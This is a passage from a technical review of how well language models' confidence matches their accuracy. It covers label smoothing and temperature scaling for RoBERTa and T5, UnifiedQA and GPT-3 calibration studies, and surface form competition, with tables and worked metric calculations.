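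The zero accuracy mentioned earlier, in some low-confidence bins of their reliability diagrams, reflects small samples. Few answers can fall in those bins because a model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability, which is at least one third when there are three labels and at least one half when there are two.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar data reduced RoBERTa's ECE to between 0.76 and 0.88 on all three familiar datasets. It also helped on MNLI, where RoBERTa's ECE fell from 3.62 to 1.46. On HellaSWAG, it barely changed RoBERTa's ECE (11.93 to 11.22) and made BERT's slightly worse. RoBERTa's best temperature $T$ was 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so the value fitted on SWAG was too low for HellaSWAG.

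**Label smoothing** instead changes the training targets, which are normally a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With $K$ labels, smoothing lowers the correct label's target to $1-\alpha$ and gives each of the others $\alpha/(K-1)$. Desai and Durrett used $\alpha = 0.1$, so with three labels the targets are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and raising the model's confidence above 0.90 no longer reduces the training loss.

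A short calculation shows why this can hurt a model that is already well calibrated. If a label has a true chance $p$ of being correct, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives it the probability

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}(1-p)$$

With three labels, label smoothing gives a probability of 0.89 to a label that is correct 99% of the time and 0.56 to one that is correct 60% of the time. This makes the model underconfident, especially where it is nearly always right. On familiar data, label smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE from 1.93 to 6.38 on SNLI and from 1.76 to 8.81 on SWAG.

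On HellaSWAG, ordinary training left RoBERTa heavily overconfident, and smoothing cut its ECE from 11.93 to 2.14. On MNLI, where RoBERTa had been less overconfident, smoothing raised its ECE from 3.62 to 4.50. Smoothing reduced the ECE in the other four combinations of model and shifted dataset. But someone using the model on new text would need labelled examples of that text to know whether smoothing had helped.

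In these tests, temperature scaling left the smoothed models less well calibrated on all three familiar datasets, even though it should be able to correct the underconfidence that smoothing causes. Desai and Durrett report this result but do not explain it.

### A challenge to the role of pretraining and size

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2022, published at the ACL conference in 2023), Chen, Yuan and colleagues doubt that such models are calibrated even on familiar data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5 to fill in a blank, such as "It was ___" before a film review, and used the probability of the chosen word as the model's confidence.

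Desai and Durrett fine-tuned for at most three passes through the data, with early stopping, and measured the finished models. Chen and colleagues instead measured calibration repeatedly as training continued. They also varied the difficulty of the data, the number of examples, the number of trainable parameters, the model's size and whether it was pretrained. Unlike Desai and Durrett, they reported mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers, as MacroCE does.

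Early in training, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds and the ECE fluctuated. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so the ECE grew, much as Guo and colleagues' explanation would predict. Confidence in wrong answers rose throughout. A low ECE may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

High accuracy can also hide overconfidence in mistakes. After fine-tuning on MNLI, T5 answered 86.5% of new MNLI examples correctly and had an ECE of 8.35. Its mean confidence in its wrong answers was 84%, but these were only 13.5% of its answers, so they had limited influence on the ECE.

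To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same networks trained from a random start. Pretraining reduced the ECE on film reviews and news topics but made little difference on MNLI or on a set of Yahoo questions. This comparison is cleaner than one between BERT and ESIM, but it concerns familiar data, where Desai and Durrett's results for pretraining were also mixed. Desai and Durrett found the largest gains on shifted data, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

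The effect of size depended on whether accuracy still had room to improve. As T5 grew to 3 billion parameters, its ECE fell on film reviews and MNLI, where the larger versions were substantially more accurate, but rose on the Yahoo questions, where accuracy had levelled off. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared two sizes each of five pretrained models and found a compatible pattern. The larger versions tended to have slightly higher ECE on familiar data and lower ECE on shifted data, although in commonsense reasoning they were better calibrated on familiar data too.

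Fine-tuning could also distort sensible probabilities learned in pretraining. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning on its original task of filling in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 points on seven datasets. They then fine-tuned it on the Quora questions. Its mean confidence rose on those questions, on the tweets and on Wikipedia text, where it approached 100% although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' tests, T5 trained on film reviews classified strings of random words as good or bad with a mean confidence of 84%.

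Filling in words and comparing questions are different tasks, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning destroyed an ability the model could have used. But He and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining improved calibration, especially on shifted data, which supports their explanation.

### Whether confidence still separated right from wrong

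Desai and Durrett did not report AUROC or any other measure of ranking, and a low ECE does not imply good ranking. Chen and colleagues' separate averages are more informative. The table shows their results for T5 after ordinary fine-tuning, in percent or percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
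| Amazon food reviews | Amazon food reviews | 91.0 | 4.9 | 97.0 | 82.1 |
| Amazon food reviews | Film reviews (SST-5) | 69.7 | 13.5 | 87.7 | 71.7 |
| Amazon food reviews | Tweets (SemEval) | 55.0 | 21.8 | 82.5 | 69.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.5 | 8.4 | 96.5 | 84.1 |
| MNLI | HANS | 55.1 | 37.3 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| MNLI | ANLI | 31.3 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 86.4 |

When T5 moved from food reviews to tweets, it became much more overconfident, and its ECE more than quadrupled. But its confidence was still about 13 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 15 points on the food reviews.

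The models trained on MNLI lost that separation. On HANS, which tests whether a model relies on superficial rules that often work but are invalid, the difference in confidence shrank to 4 points. On ANLI, both T5 and RoBERTa were more confident when they were wrong. RoBERTa's average confidence was 91.9% when wrong and 88.7% when right. These averages suggest that confidence was a misleading way to choose answers, but they don't show how accuracy changed with confidence. ANLI is also an extreme case, because people wrote its examples over three rounds to fool models. This may favour confident mistakes, and ordinary unfamiliar text may not have the same effect.

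Unfamiliar text can be easier than the text a model was trained on. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a difficult set of sentiment examples and tested it on the easier Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5% and the ECE fell from 17.1 to 12.5. The ECE fell because RoBERTa made fewer mistakes, even though its mean confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% to 92%. T5's ECE barely changed in the same test.

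A low ECE on familiar data may also depend on cues that fail elsewhere. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz measured how often BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models relied on words or punctuation strongly associated with a label, such as an exclamation mark in a positive review. They report that better-calibrated models tended to rely on such shortcuts more, but their evidence is uneven. When the models sorted questions by type, BERT used shortcuts most often but had by far the highest ECE.

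Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the separation between right and wrong answers directly, by training a second T5 to predict whether the first one's answers were right. On the Amazon reviews, mean confidence fell from 82% to 3% for wrong answers, but only from 97% to 77% for right ones. The ECE still rose from 4.9 to 20.7, because the new confidence was too low overall. One likely cause is that the second model was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas 91% of the first model's answers were right. Recalibration could correct much of that error without losing the better separation.

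On ANLI, the second model lowered confidence for both right and wrong answers, but mean confidence was still higher for wrong answers (45%) than for right ones (34%). Temperature scaling took about 10 points off both averages and also left confidence higher for wrong answers.

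## T5, UnifiedQA, BART and GPT-2 on question answering (2021)

Jiang and colleagues tested models that write their answers as text and so assign probabilities to everything they could write, whereas Desai and Durrett's models chose from a short, fixed list of labels. Their paper was released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2021. It is the source of the "relatively emphatic no" quoted earlier, though its figures differ considerably between models.

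The main experiments used two models, T5 and UnifiedQA, with 3 billion parameters each. Google trained T5 to fill in missing pieces of web text. UnifiedQA is T5 after further training on question-answering datasets, all converted to one format. For comparison, the researchers also tested versions with 11 billion parameters and two smaller models of other designs, BART (0.4 billion) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion).

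### What the confidence figures cover

For a multiple-choice question, the model receives the question, the lettered options and any accompanying passage. Its confidence in each option is the normalized probability $P_N$ described earlier, and its answer is the option with the highest $P_N$.

In the photosynthesis example, the model initially gave a probability of 1.00 to respiration, which is wrong. After the researchers fine-tuned it to improve its calibration, it gave 0.83 to the correct answer, photosynthesis, and 0.14 to respiration. The paper's table attributes this example to T5, but its main text attributes it to UnifiedQA, which is a fine-tuned T5.

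Other questions are answered with a phrase from a passage. A passage contains too many phrases to score them all, so the researchers took the ten most probable first tokens that occur in it, scored the phrases that begin there, and kept the best five. The confidences for these five add up to 1 even if the right phrase is not among them. The researchers left out questions with free-form answers because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and they had no reliable way to mark it.

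They calculated ECE over all the options, including those the model rejected. Each multiple-choice question has one right option and confidences that add up to 1. With four options, mean confidence and the share of options that are right are therefore both 0.25, whatever the model does, and underconfidence in some bins must offset any overconfidence in others. A model that gave every option a confidence of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0, even though it couldn't distinguish right options from wrong ones.

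At the other extreme, suppose a model always puts all its confidence on one of $K$ options and is right with frequency $a$. The chosen options make up $1/K$ of the total and have a gap of $1-a$. The others have confidence 0 but are right with frequency $(1-a)/(K-1)$. So

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{K}(1-a) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

With four options and 43.7% accuracy, the ECE is about 0.28. Counting only the chosen options would give the same model an ECE of 0.563.

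### How far confidence was from accuracy

The ordinary test sets in the table include questions on stories, social situations and English comprehension. The exam questions come from MMLU, a harder benchmark that covers many subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, exam | ECE, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.268 | 0.248 |
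| T5 | 11 billion | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.274 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.479 | 0.175 |
| BART | 0.4 billion | 0.295 | 0.225 | – | – |
| BART, fine-tuned like UnifiedQA | 0.4 billion | 0.662 | 0.166 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | 0.272 | 0.244 | – | – |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned like UnifiedQA | 0.7 billion | 0.414 | 0.243 | – | – |

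An ECE of 0.222 understates how overconfident UnifiedQA was in the answers it gave to exam questions. Overconfidence and underconfidence must balance across the options, so half of the ECE, or 0.111 per option, comes from overconfident bins. Over four options, that is about 0.44 of excess confidence per question. UnifiedQA was right 44% of the time, so if nearly all of the excess was on the chosen option, its average confidence in its answers was about 0.88. This is only an estimate, but it shows why the ECE can't be compared with Desai and Durrett's figures, which cover only the label the model picked.

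On the exam questions, the original T5 scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It still concentrated its confidence on some options, when spreading it evenly would have given an ECE near 0. Fine-tuning on question answering usually improved both accuracy and calibration, but GPT-2's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points while its ECE stayed the same.

Larger models were better calibrated, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found for image networks. Part of the improvement comes from accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to be overconfident. By the formula above, if UnifiedQA had always been fully confident, its ECE on the exam questions would have fallen by about 7% as its accuracy rose from 0.437 to 0.479. It fell by 21%, so the 11-billion-parameter version was probably less extreme in its confidence as well as more accurate. Jiang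 and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger language models are better at modelling text and memorizing facts, and that their training, unlike that of the image networks, is not limited by a small dataset. Chen and colleagues and *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* later found less consistent effects of size for fine-tuned models on familiar data.

### Whether the more confident answers were more often right

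Jiang and colleagues write that UnifiedQA's probabilities were barely correlated with being right, but they give no correlation coefficient or AUROC. A rough check using the accuracy figures shows that this description is too harsh for UnifiedQA, though fair for T5. On the exam questions, the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA's favoured option was right 43.7% of the time. The other 56.3% is split among three rejected options, or about 19% each, so the favoured option was more than twice as likely to be right as a rejected one. For T5, the favoured option was right 26.8% of the time and each rejected option 24.4% on average.

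According to the paper's discussion of its reliability diagrams, UnifiedQA's high-confidence options on the ordinary test sets were right less often than their confidence implied. Because the gaps must balance, low-confidence options were right more often than theirs implied. This pattern would appear if accuracy rose with confidence but too slowly, and the paper never claims that accuracy fell as confidence rose. Most of the confidences were close to 0 or 1, so the bins in between held few options, and a dip in accuracy there could easily be due to chance.

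The diagram for the repaired model is more informative. After the researchers applied several repairs and fitted the temperature on the test sets themselves, the diagram followed the diagonal almost perfectly, so accuracy rose with confidence. Temperature scaling largely preserves the order of the options, so the model probably had no large reversal before that step either.

But these diagrams mix chosen and rejected options, so a curve can rise simply because low-confidence options are mostly rejected ones and high-confidence options are mostly chosen ones. The study does not report whether chosen options with a confidence of 0.95 are right more often than chosen options with 0.60, which someone would need to know to decide which of the model's answers to trust.

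### Fine-tuning on the options

UnifiedQA's original training raised the probability of the correct answer's text among all possible texts. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it further with two losses that compare the correct option with the other options. They used the training questions from seven multiple-choice datasets that were not used in the tests.

The **softmax loss** is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(s(Y))}{\sum_{Y'}\exp(s(Y'))}$$

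where $s(Y)$ is the logarithm of the probability of option $Y$. Since $\exp(s(Y))$ is that probability itself, the fraction is exactly the normalized confidence in the correct option. In the made-up example with raw probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.12, the original loss would be −log 0.30, or about 1.20, and the softmax loss −log 0.60, or about 0.51. Moving probability from some unlisted answer to photosynthesis lowers both. Moving it from respiration to an unlisted answer lowers only the softmax loss.

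The **margin loss** adds up a penalty for every wrong option whose score comes too close to that of the correct one:

$$L = \sum_{Y' \neq Y}\max\bigl(0,\; \tau + s(Y') - s(Y)\bigr)$$

Once the correct option leads every other by the margin $\tau$, the margin loss is 0 and training stops pushing the model to become more confident. With a margin of 2 and three wrong options exactly that far behind, for example, training would stop at a confidence of 1/(1 + 3e⁻²), or about 0.71. The softmax loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 1, and Guo and colleagues attributed overconfidence to this. This difference may explain why the margin loss gave the lower ECE here.

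The table gives the results for the 3-billion UnifiedQA. Each repair below the margin loss starts from the model fine-tuned with that loss.

| Repair | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, exam | ECE, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| Softmax loss | 0.767 | 0.065 | 0.433 | 0.161 |
| Margin loss | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.431 | 0.144 |
| + temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.431 | 0.075 |
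| + decision trees | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.431 | 0.088 |
| + paraphrased answers | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| + retrieved evidence | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.130 |
| + temperature, paraphrases and evidence | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.431 | 0.079 |

The definition of $s(Y)$ in the loss seems to have affected calibration. In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues used the average log probability per token instead of the total. With the average, the margin loss reduced the ECE on the ordinary sets only to 0.088. Softmax fine-tuning of the 11-billion-parameter model raised the ECE from 0.067 to 0.087 on the ordinary sets and from 0.175 to 0.241 on the exam questions. With the total, it lowered the ECE to 0.041 and 0.129. The likely reason is that they calculated confidence from the total, so when options differ in length, training on the average can move confidence in the wrong direction.

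### Why the fitted temperature was too high

Temperature scaling almost halved the remaining ECE on the exam questions, from 0.144 to 0.075, without changing any answers. On the ordinary sets, it overcorrected. When the researchers combined it with the other fixes, the probabilities of the high-confidence options went from too high to too low.

The temperature fitted on questions from the seven training datasets was 1.35. Fitting it on the ordinary test sets would have given 1.13. If an option has a confidence of 0.90 and its only rival has 0.10, a temperature of 1.35 lowers the higher confidence to about 0.84, and a temperature of 1.13 lowers it to about 0.87.

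The fitting datasets were harder for UnifiedQA than the test sets. Before any correction, it answered 72.7% of the fitting questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.133, compared with 76.9% and 0.095 on the test sets. It was more overconfident on the fitting datasets, so it needed a higher temperature there. The exam questions, which it answered correctly less than half the time, probably needed an even higher temperature. A single temperature fitted on one mixture of questions could not suit both tests.

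Besides the model's confidence, the decision trees use how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, how unlikely the question's text is under the model, and the lengths of the question and answer. Hundreds of these small trees can in principle make adjustments that a temperature can't, such as lowering confidence only on unfamiliar-looking questions, but here they did slightly worse than the temperature on both tests. On the 11-billion-parameter model, they raised the ECE on the ordinary sets from 0.034 to 0.065, nearly undoing the gain from fine-tuning. This contradicts the paper's statement that such post-processing is effective on all datasets.

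Even a well-fitted temperature may not make confidence scores any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When Si and colleagues fitted and tested a temperature on the same dataset, the ECE of one version of their Wikipedia system fell from 0.482 to 0.027, but its MacroCE worsened slightly, from 0.442 to 0.444. Jiang and colleagues report no measure that would show whether UnifiedQA has the same problem.

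### When wordings compete for probability

These tests also had the problem, mentioned earlier, that an answer can be worded in many ways. One question says that Addison had practised for a driving exam for months, and asks whether Addison is excited, careless or devoted. The correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of only 0.04. When the researchers reworded the answer, "dedicated" had a probability of 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11.

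The four figures add up to 1.48, so they can't all come from a single probability distribution. They would make sense if the researchers had compared each wording separately with the other two options, but the paper does not explain them. Either way, the example shows that a low probability for "devoted" did not mean that the model gave every wording of that idea a low probability.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its name. In its example, a model has to choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option.

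Normalizing over the options can then turn a sensible prediction into a confident mistake. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "bathtub", which is not an option, 0.01 to "whirlpool bath", 0.03 to "puddle" and almost nothing to the two cups. After normalization, it answers "puddle" with confidence 0.75. If the probability of "bathtub" were added to that of "whirlpool bath", the model would answer correctly with confidence 0.97.

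Wording can have a large effect on the probabilities that real models assign. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 to continue "The bar closed because", the log probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM". The second continuation is about 55 times less probable, though it explains the closing just as well.

To correct for this, they divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "because", so that unusual wording doesn't lower the option's score. For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier science questions of ARC. The scores help to choose an answer, but they can exceed 1, so they would need further work before they could be used as confidence estimates.

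The evidence that competing wordings caused the errors is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect, so that the model scored the same final sentence after each option and the options no longer competed. If competition had been causing errors, this should have raised accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest GPT-3, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%.

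Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings of the same answer could change which option a model picks. The missing probability is the probability that falls outside the listed options. Even if all of it belongs to other wordings of the second-best option, that option can't overtake the best one unless the missing probability is at least as large as the gap between them. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the missing probability is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the answer can't change. The confidence could still be wrong, because normalizing gives "whirlpool bath" 0.61, but if the missing 0.10 belonged to "puddle", it should be 0.55.

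When the prompt lists the options, models assign much less probability to other text. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers from models trained to follow instructions. Listing the options lowered accuracy for some models without that training.

### Paraphrases, retrieved evidence and the combination

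To include the probability of other wordings, Jiang and colleagues translated each option into German and back to get up to 100 versions, then added up the probabilities of the five most frequent. The ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.051 on the ordinary test sets and from 0.144 to 0.122 on the exam questions. Using more paraphrases helped further, but there was little gain beyond ten. On questions that ask for a phrase from a passage, paraphrasing did not change the ECE.

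These gains are small compared with the jump from 0.04 to 0.94 in the Addison example. One likely reason is that UnifiedQA's prompt already included the options and the model had learned to repeat one of them, which Wiegreffe and colleagues note it did 99.4% of the time on OpenbookQA. Other wordings receive little probability on questions like those, so the Addison example is probably unusual. Competition between wordings can therefore explain only part of UnifiedQA's overconfidence.

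The researchers also added the first three sentences of the Wikipedia article ranked most relevant to the prompt. On the ordinary sets, this lowered the ECE about as much as paraphrasing did but reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, possibly because an article chosen by matching words is often irrelevant.

Combining the margin loss, temperature scaling, paraphrases and retrieved evidence lowered the ECE on the ordinary sets from 0.095 to 0.044. The margin loss alone accounted for three quarters of that improvement. Adding only temperature scaling to it gave an ECE of 0.049 and did slightly better than the full combination on the exam questions. The full combination also lowered accuracy on the ordinary sets by 2 points, and for BART by 4 points compared with the margin loss alone, although the paper states that its methods improve calibration without sacrificing accuracy.

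On the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, the margin loss reduced the ECE on the ordinary sets from 0.067 to 0.034, and the combination lowered it only slightly further, to 0.032. Ordinary fine-tuning had not improved GPT-2's calibration, but the margin loss and temperature scaling together cut its ECE from 0.243 to 0.067, though its accuracy was still only 45%.

Calibration was harder to improve on questions that ask for a phrase from a passage, where the combination lowered UnifiedQA's ECE only from 0.114 to 0.104. Jiang and colleagues suspect that candidate answers picked by the model are harder to calibrate than options written by people. Their example supports this. When asked who cannot be said to commit civil disobedience, the model divided its probability among at most five phrases, including both "head of government" and "head of government of a country".

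## GPT-3's confidence in 57 exam subjects (2021)

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was far larger than the models in the previous sections, with 175 billion parameters in its biggest version. It also needs no fine-tuning for a new task, because users can describe the task in the prompt, often with a few solved examples. Its confidence therefore avoids the distortions that fine-tuning seemed to cause in RoBERTa and T5.

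*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), published at the ICLR conference in 2021, introduced MMLU, the exam benchmark that Jiang and colleagues also used, and tested GPT-3's calibration on it. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with questions that students collected from practice exams and other free sources. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that evaluations of virtually all language models report MMLU prominently.

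### How the test worked

The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions, and asks a new question with four lettered options. It ends with "Answer:", and the researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. They take the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model's confidence must be the probability of that letter, since averaging over all four options would always give 0.25.

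Using letters avoids the competition between wordings that complicated Jiang and colleagues' results. But GPT-3 has to choose a letter without first writing out any working, which is a handicap in subjects that need calculation.

For each subject, the researchers compared the average confidence with the accuracy, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with five.

| | No examples | Five examples |
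|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Largest gap in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Part of any gap is due to chance. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, which gives their accuracy a standard error of almost 5 points. If all 57 subjects were that small, a perfectly calibrated model's largest gap would typically be about 12 points. If each had 247 questions, the actual average, it would be about 8 points. The 14-point gap is therefore not far above what chance could produce, but the 24-point gap is well beyond it, at almost five standard errors even if it occurred in one of the smallest subjects.

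Hendrycks and colleagues also report an RMS calibration error of 19.4% for elementary mathematics with no examples in the prompt. This measure groups answers by confidence, so it can reveal errors that cancel out in the subject's average. But the figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the bin size. For a perfectly calibrated model with 30% accuracy on 100 questions, noise alone could produce an RMS error of about 14% with ten equal bins, but under 5% with a single bin.

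Asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells (ordinary body cells) contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. The researchers found that many of its other confident mistakes were also right answers to slightly different questions. T5's answer to the photosynthesis question was similar, since respiration uses oxygen and sugar rather than producing them. But a well-calibrated model would also get one in forty answers wrong at this confidence, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-3 did. GPT-3 made the chromosome mistake with the prompt that included solved examples, which gave better calibration than the other prompt.

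### Was confidence "only weakly related" to accuracy?

The paper describes GPT-3's confidence as "only weakly related" to its accuracy when the model is given no examples, which understates a correlation of 0.63. If the subject averages roughly follow a bell curve, the subject with higher confidence in a random pair also has higher accuracy about 72% of the time. With five examples, the correlation is 0.81 and this figure rises to 80%. Chance variation in the measured accuracies tends to lower a correlation, so the true relationship is probably slightly stronger.

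The paper's wording is partly defensible, though. Using the best-fitting straight line to predict each subject's accuracy from GPT-3's confidence would give errors only 22% smaller than guessing the average accuracy every time. At a correlation of 0.81, the errors would be 41% smaller. Confidence and accuracy could fairly be called "moderately related" when GPT-3 was given no examples and "strongly related" when it was given five.

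A correlation also doesn't measure whether the confidence figures are too high or too low overall. Adding 20 points to the confidence in every subject would leave the correlation at 0.63. The paper's broader conclusion that GPT-3 is uncalibrated is based on the gaps between confidence and accuracy rather than the correlation.

### What subject averages leave out

Subject averages show where a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and they can help a developer decide where to use the model. With five examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy but only 26% of those on college chemistry. Its average confidence would have been a useful guide to such differences, since its correlation with accuracy was 0.81.

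They don't show whether the more confident answers within a subject are more often right. Here are two made-up subjects with 100 questions each.

| | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 50 at confidence 0.30, 35 of them right; 50 at 0.70, 15 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Physics | 60 at 0.50, none right; 40 at 0.85, all right | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

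The model's average confidence matches its average accuracy in history, while in physics the two differ by as much as they did in GPT-3's worst subject. But a student could rely completely on the model's confidence to decide which physics answers to trust, whereas in history its less confident answers are more likely to be correct. This could happen even if average confidence and accuracy were strongly correlated across subjects, as in the earlier example of model E.

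"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" claims in its abstract that models "frequently do not know when they are wrong". This claim is about individual answers, so the averages for the 57 subjects don't test it. The RMS error comes closer to testing it but, like the ECE, doesn't measure whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

### A later GPT-3 model ranked its answers well

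Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) did test the order of individual answers in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2023 and shares its first author with *Re-Examining Calibration*. Its "GPT-3" is code-davinci-002, a later model in the same family, also known as GPT-3.5.

The model wrote short answers from memory to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA is the hardest of the three because its questions need at least two steps of reasoning. The researchers compared the model with DPR-BERT, the Wikipedia system from *Re-Examining Calibration*. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

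They obtained GPT-3's confidence in two ways. One uses the token probabilities, adjusted for the answer's length. For an answer of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{confidence} = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_N)^{1/N}$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the confidence is √0.36 = 0.60. Without the root, longer answers would nearly always have lower confidence. But the root is not the probability of the answer, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match accuracy.

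In the other method, the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness. The most frequent answer counts as its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that answer is its confidence. This measures agreement among the attempts and can only take values in steps of 0.1.

In the table, ECE is in percentage points. The last column is the Brier score the same system would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its overall accuracy.

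| Questions | System and confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | DPR-BERT | 36.1 | 29.4 | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3, token probability | 40.5 | 18.9 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3, agreement | 40.2 | 14.3 | 0.201 | 0.240 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3, token probability | 73.8 | 3.8 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
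| TriviaQA | GPT-3, agreement | 73.2 | 11.9 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3, token probability | 29.8 | 25.0 | 0.235 | 0.209 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3, agreement | 28.5 | 20.7 | 0.199 | 0.204 |

GPT-3 was better calibrated than DPR-BERT on Natural Questions with either method, but only its token probabilities on TriviaQA were well calibrated. On HotpotQA, its token probabilities had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence level would have had. Si and colleagues report that most of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Exact matching probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since it marks "NYC" wrong if the reference answer is "New York City".

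The ranking results are much better. GPT-3 was right on 83.1% of the tenth of its Natural Questions answers with the highest token probability, compared with 60.1% for DPR-BERT's most confident tenth. The paper gives the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of answers. The table shows the accuracy of each tenth in percent, derived from those figures to within about a point, and an approximate AUROC calculated from the accuracies of the tenths.

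| Tenth, by confidence | DPR-BERT, Natural Questions | Token probability, Natural Questions | Agreement, Natural Questions | Token probability, TriviaQA | Token probability, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 60 | 83 | 77 | 95 | 68 |
| 2 | 38 | 72 | 72 | 92 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 | 64 | 90 | 46 |
| 4 | 35 | 43 | 50 | 85 | 39 |
| 5 | 36 | 41 | 46 | 81 | 30 |
| 6 | 38 | 28 | 37 | 77 | 23 |
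| 7 | 37 | 29 | 25 | 70 | 17 |
| 8 | 32 | 23 | 18 | 65 | 10 |
| 9 | 26 | 19 | 9 | 51 | 6 |
| 10 (lowest) | 19 | 12 | 3 | 33 | 4 |
| *Approximate AUROC* | *0.61* | *0.76* | *0.80* | *0.76* | *0.78* |

GPT-3's accuracy falls with its confidence at every step but one, and that exception is small enough that it could be due to rounding. DPR-BERT's accuracy hardly changes from the second tenth to the seventh, so its confidence is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones in that range.

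GPT-3's ECE was more than six times as high on HotpotQA as on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was about the same. Its confidence on HotpotQA was far too high, but recalibration could fix much of the error because correct answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

GPT-3 was also slightly more accurate than DPR-BERT on Natural Questions, and that alone could make its most confident answers look better. Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that the larger of two Qwen2.5 models had an ECE 21.8 points lower than the smaller one, based on the confidence each model stated. After any of three adjustments for accuracy, the difference was 3 points or less.

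Si and colleagues tested whether higher overall accuracy explained GPT-3's advantage by choosing a subset of Natural Questions on which each method was right 35% of the time. The most confident tenth of answers was then 82.5% accurate for GPT-3's token probabilities, 70.5% for agreement and 59.2% for DPR-BERT, so overall accuracy doesn't explain the advantage. (The text beside these figures swaps the two systems and credits DPR-BERT with the better result.) But DPR-BERT is a weak comparison because its ranking was poor, and the two systems differ in size, training and access to Wikipedia, any of which might account for the difference.

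### More examples raised accuracy but not calibration

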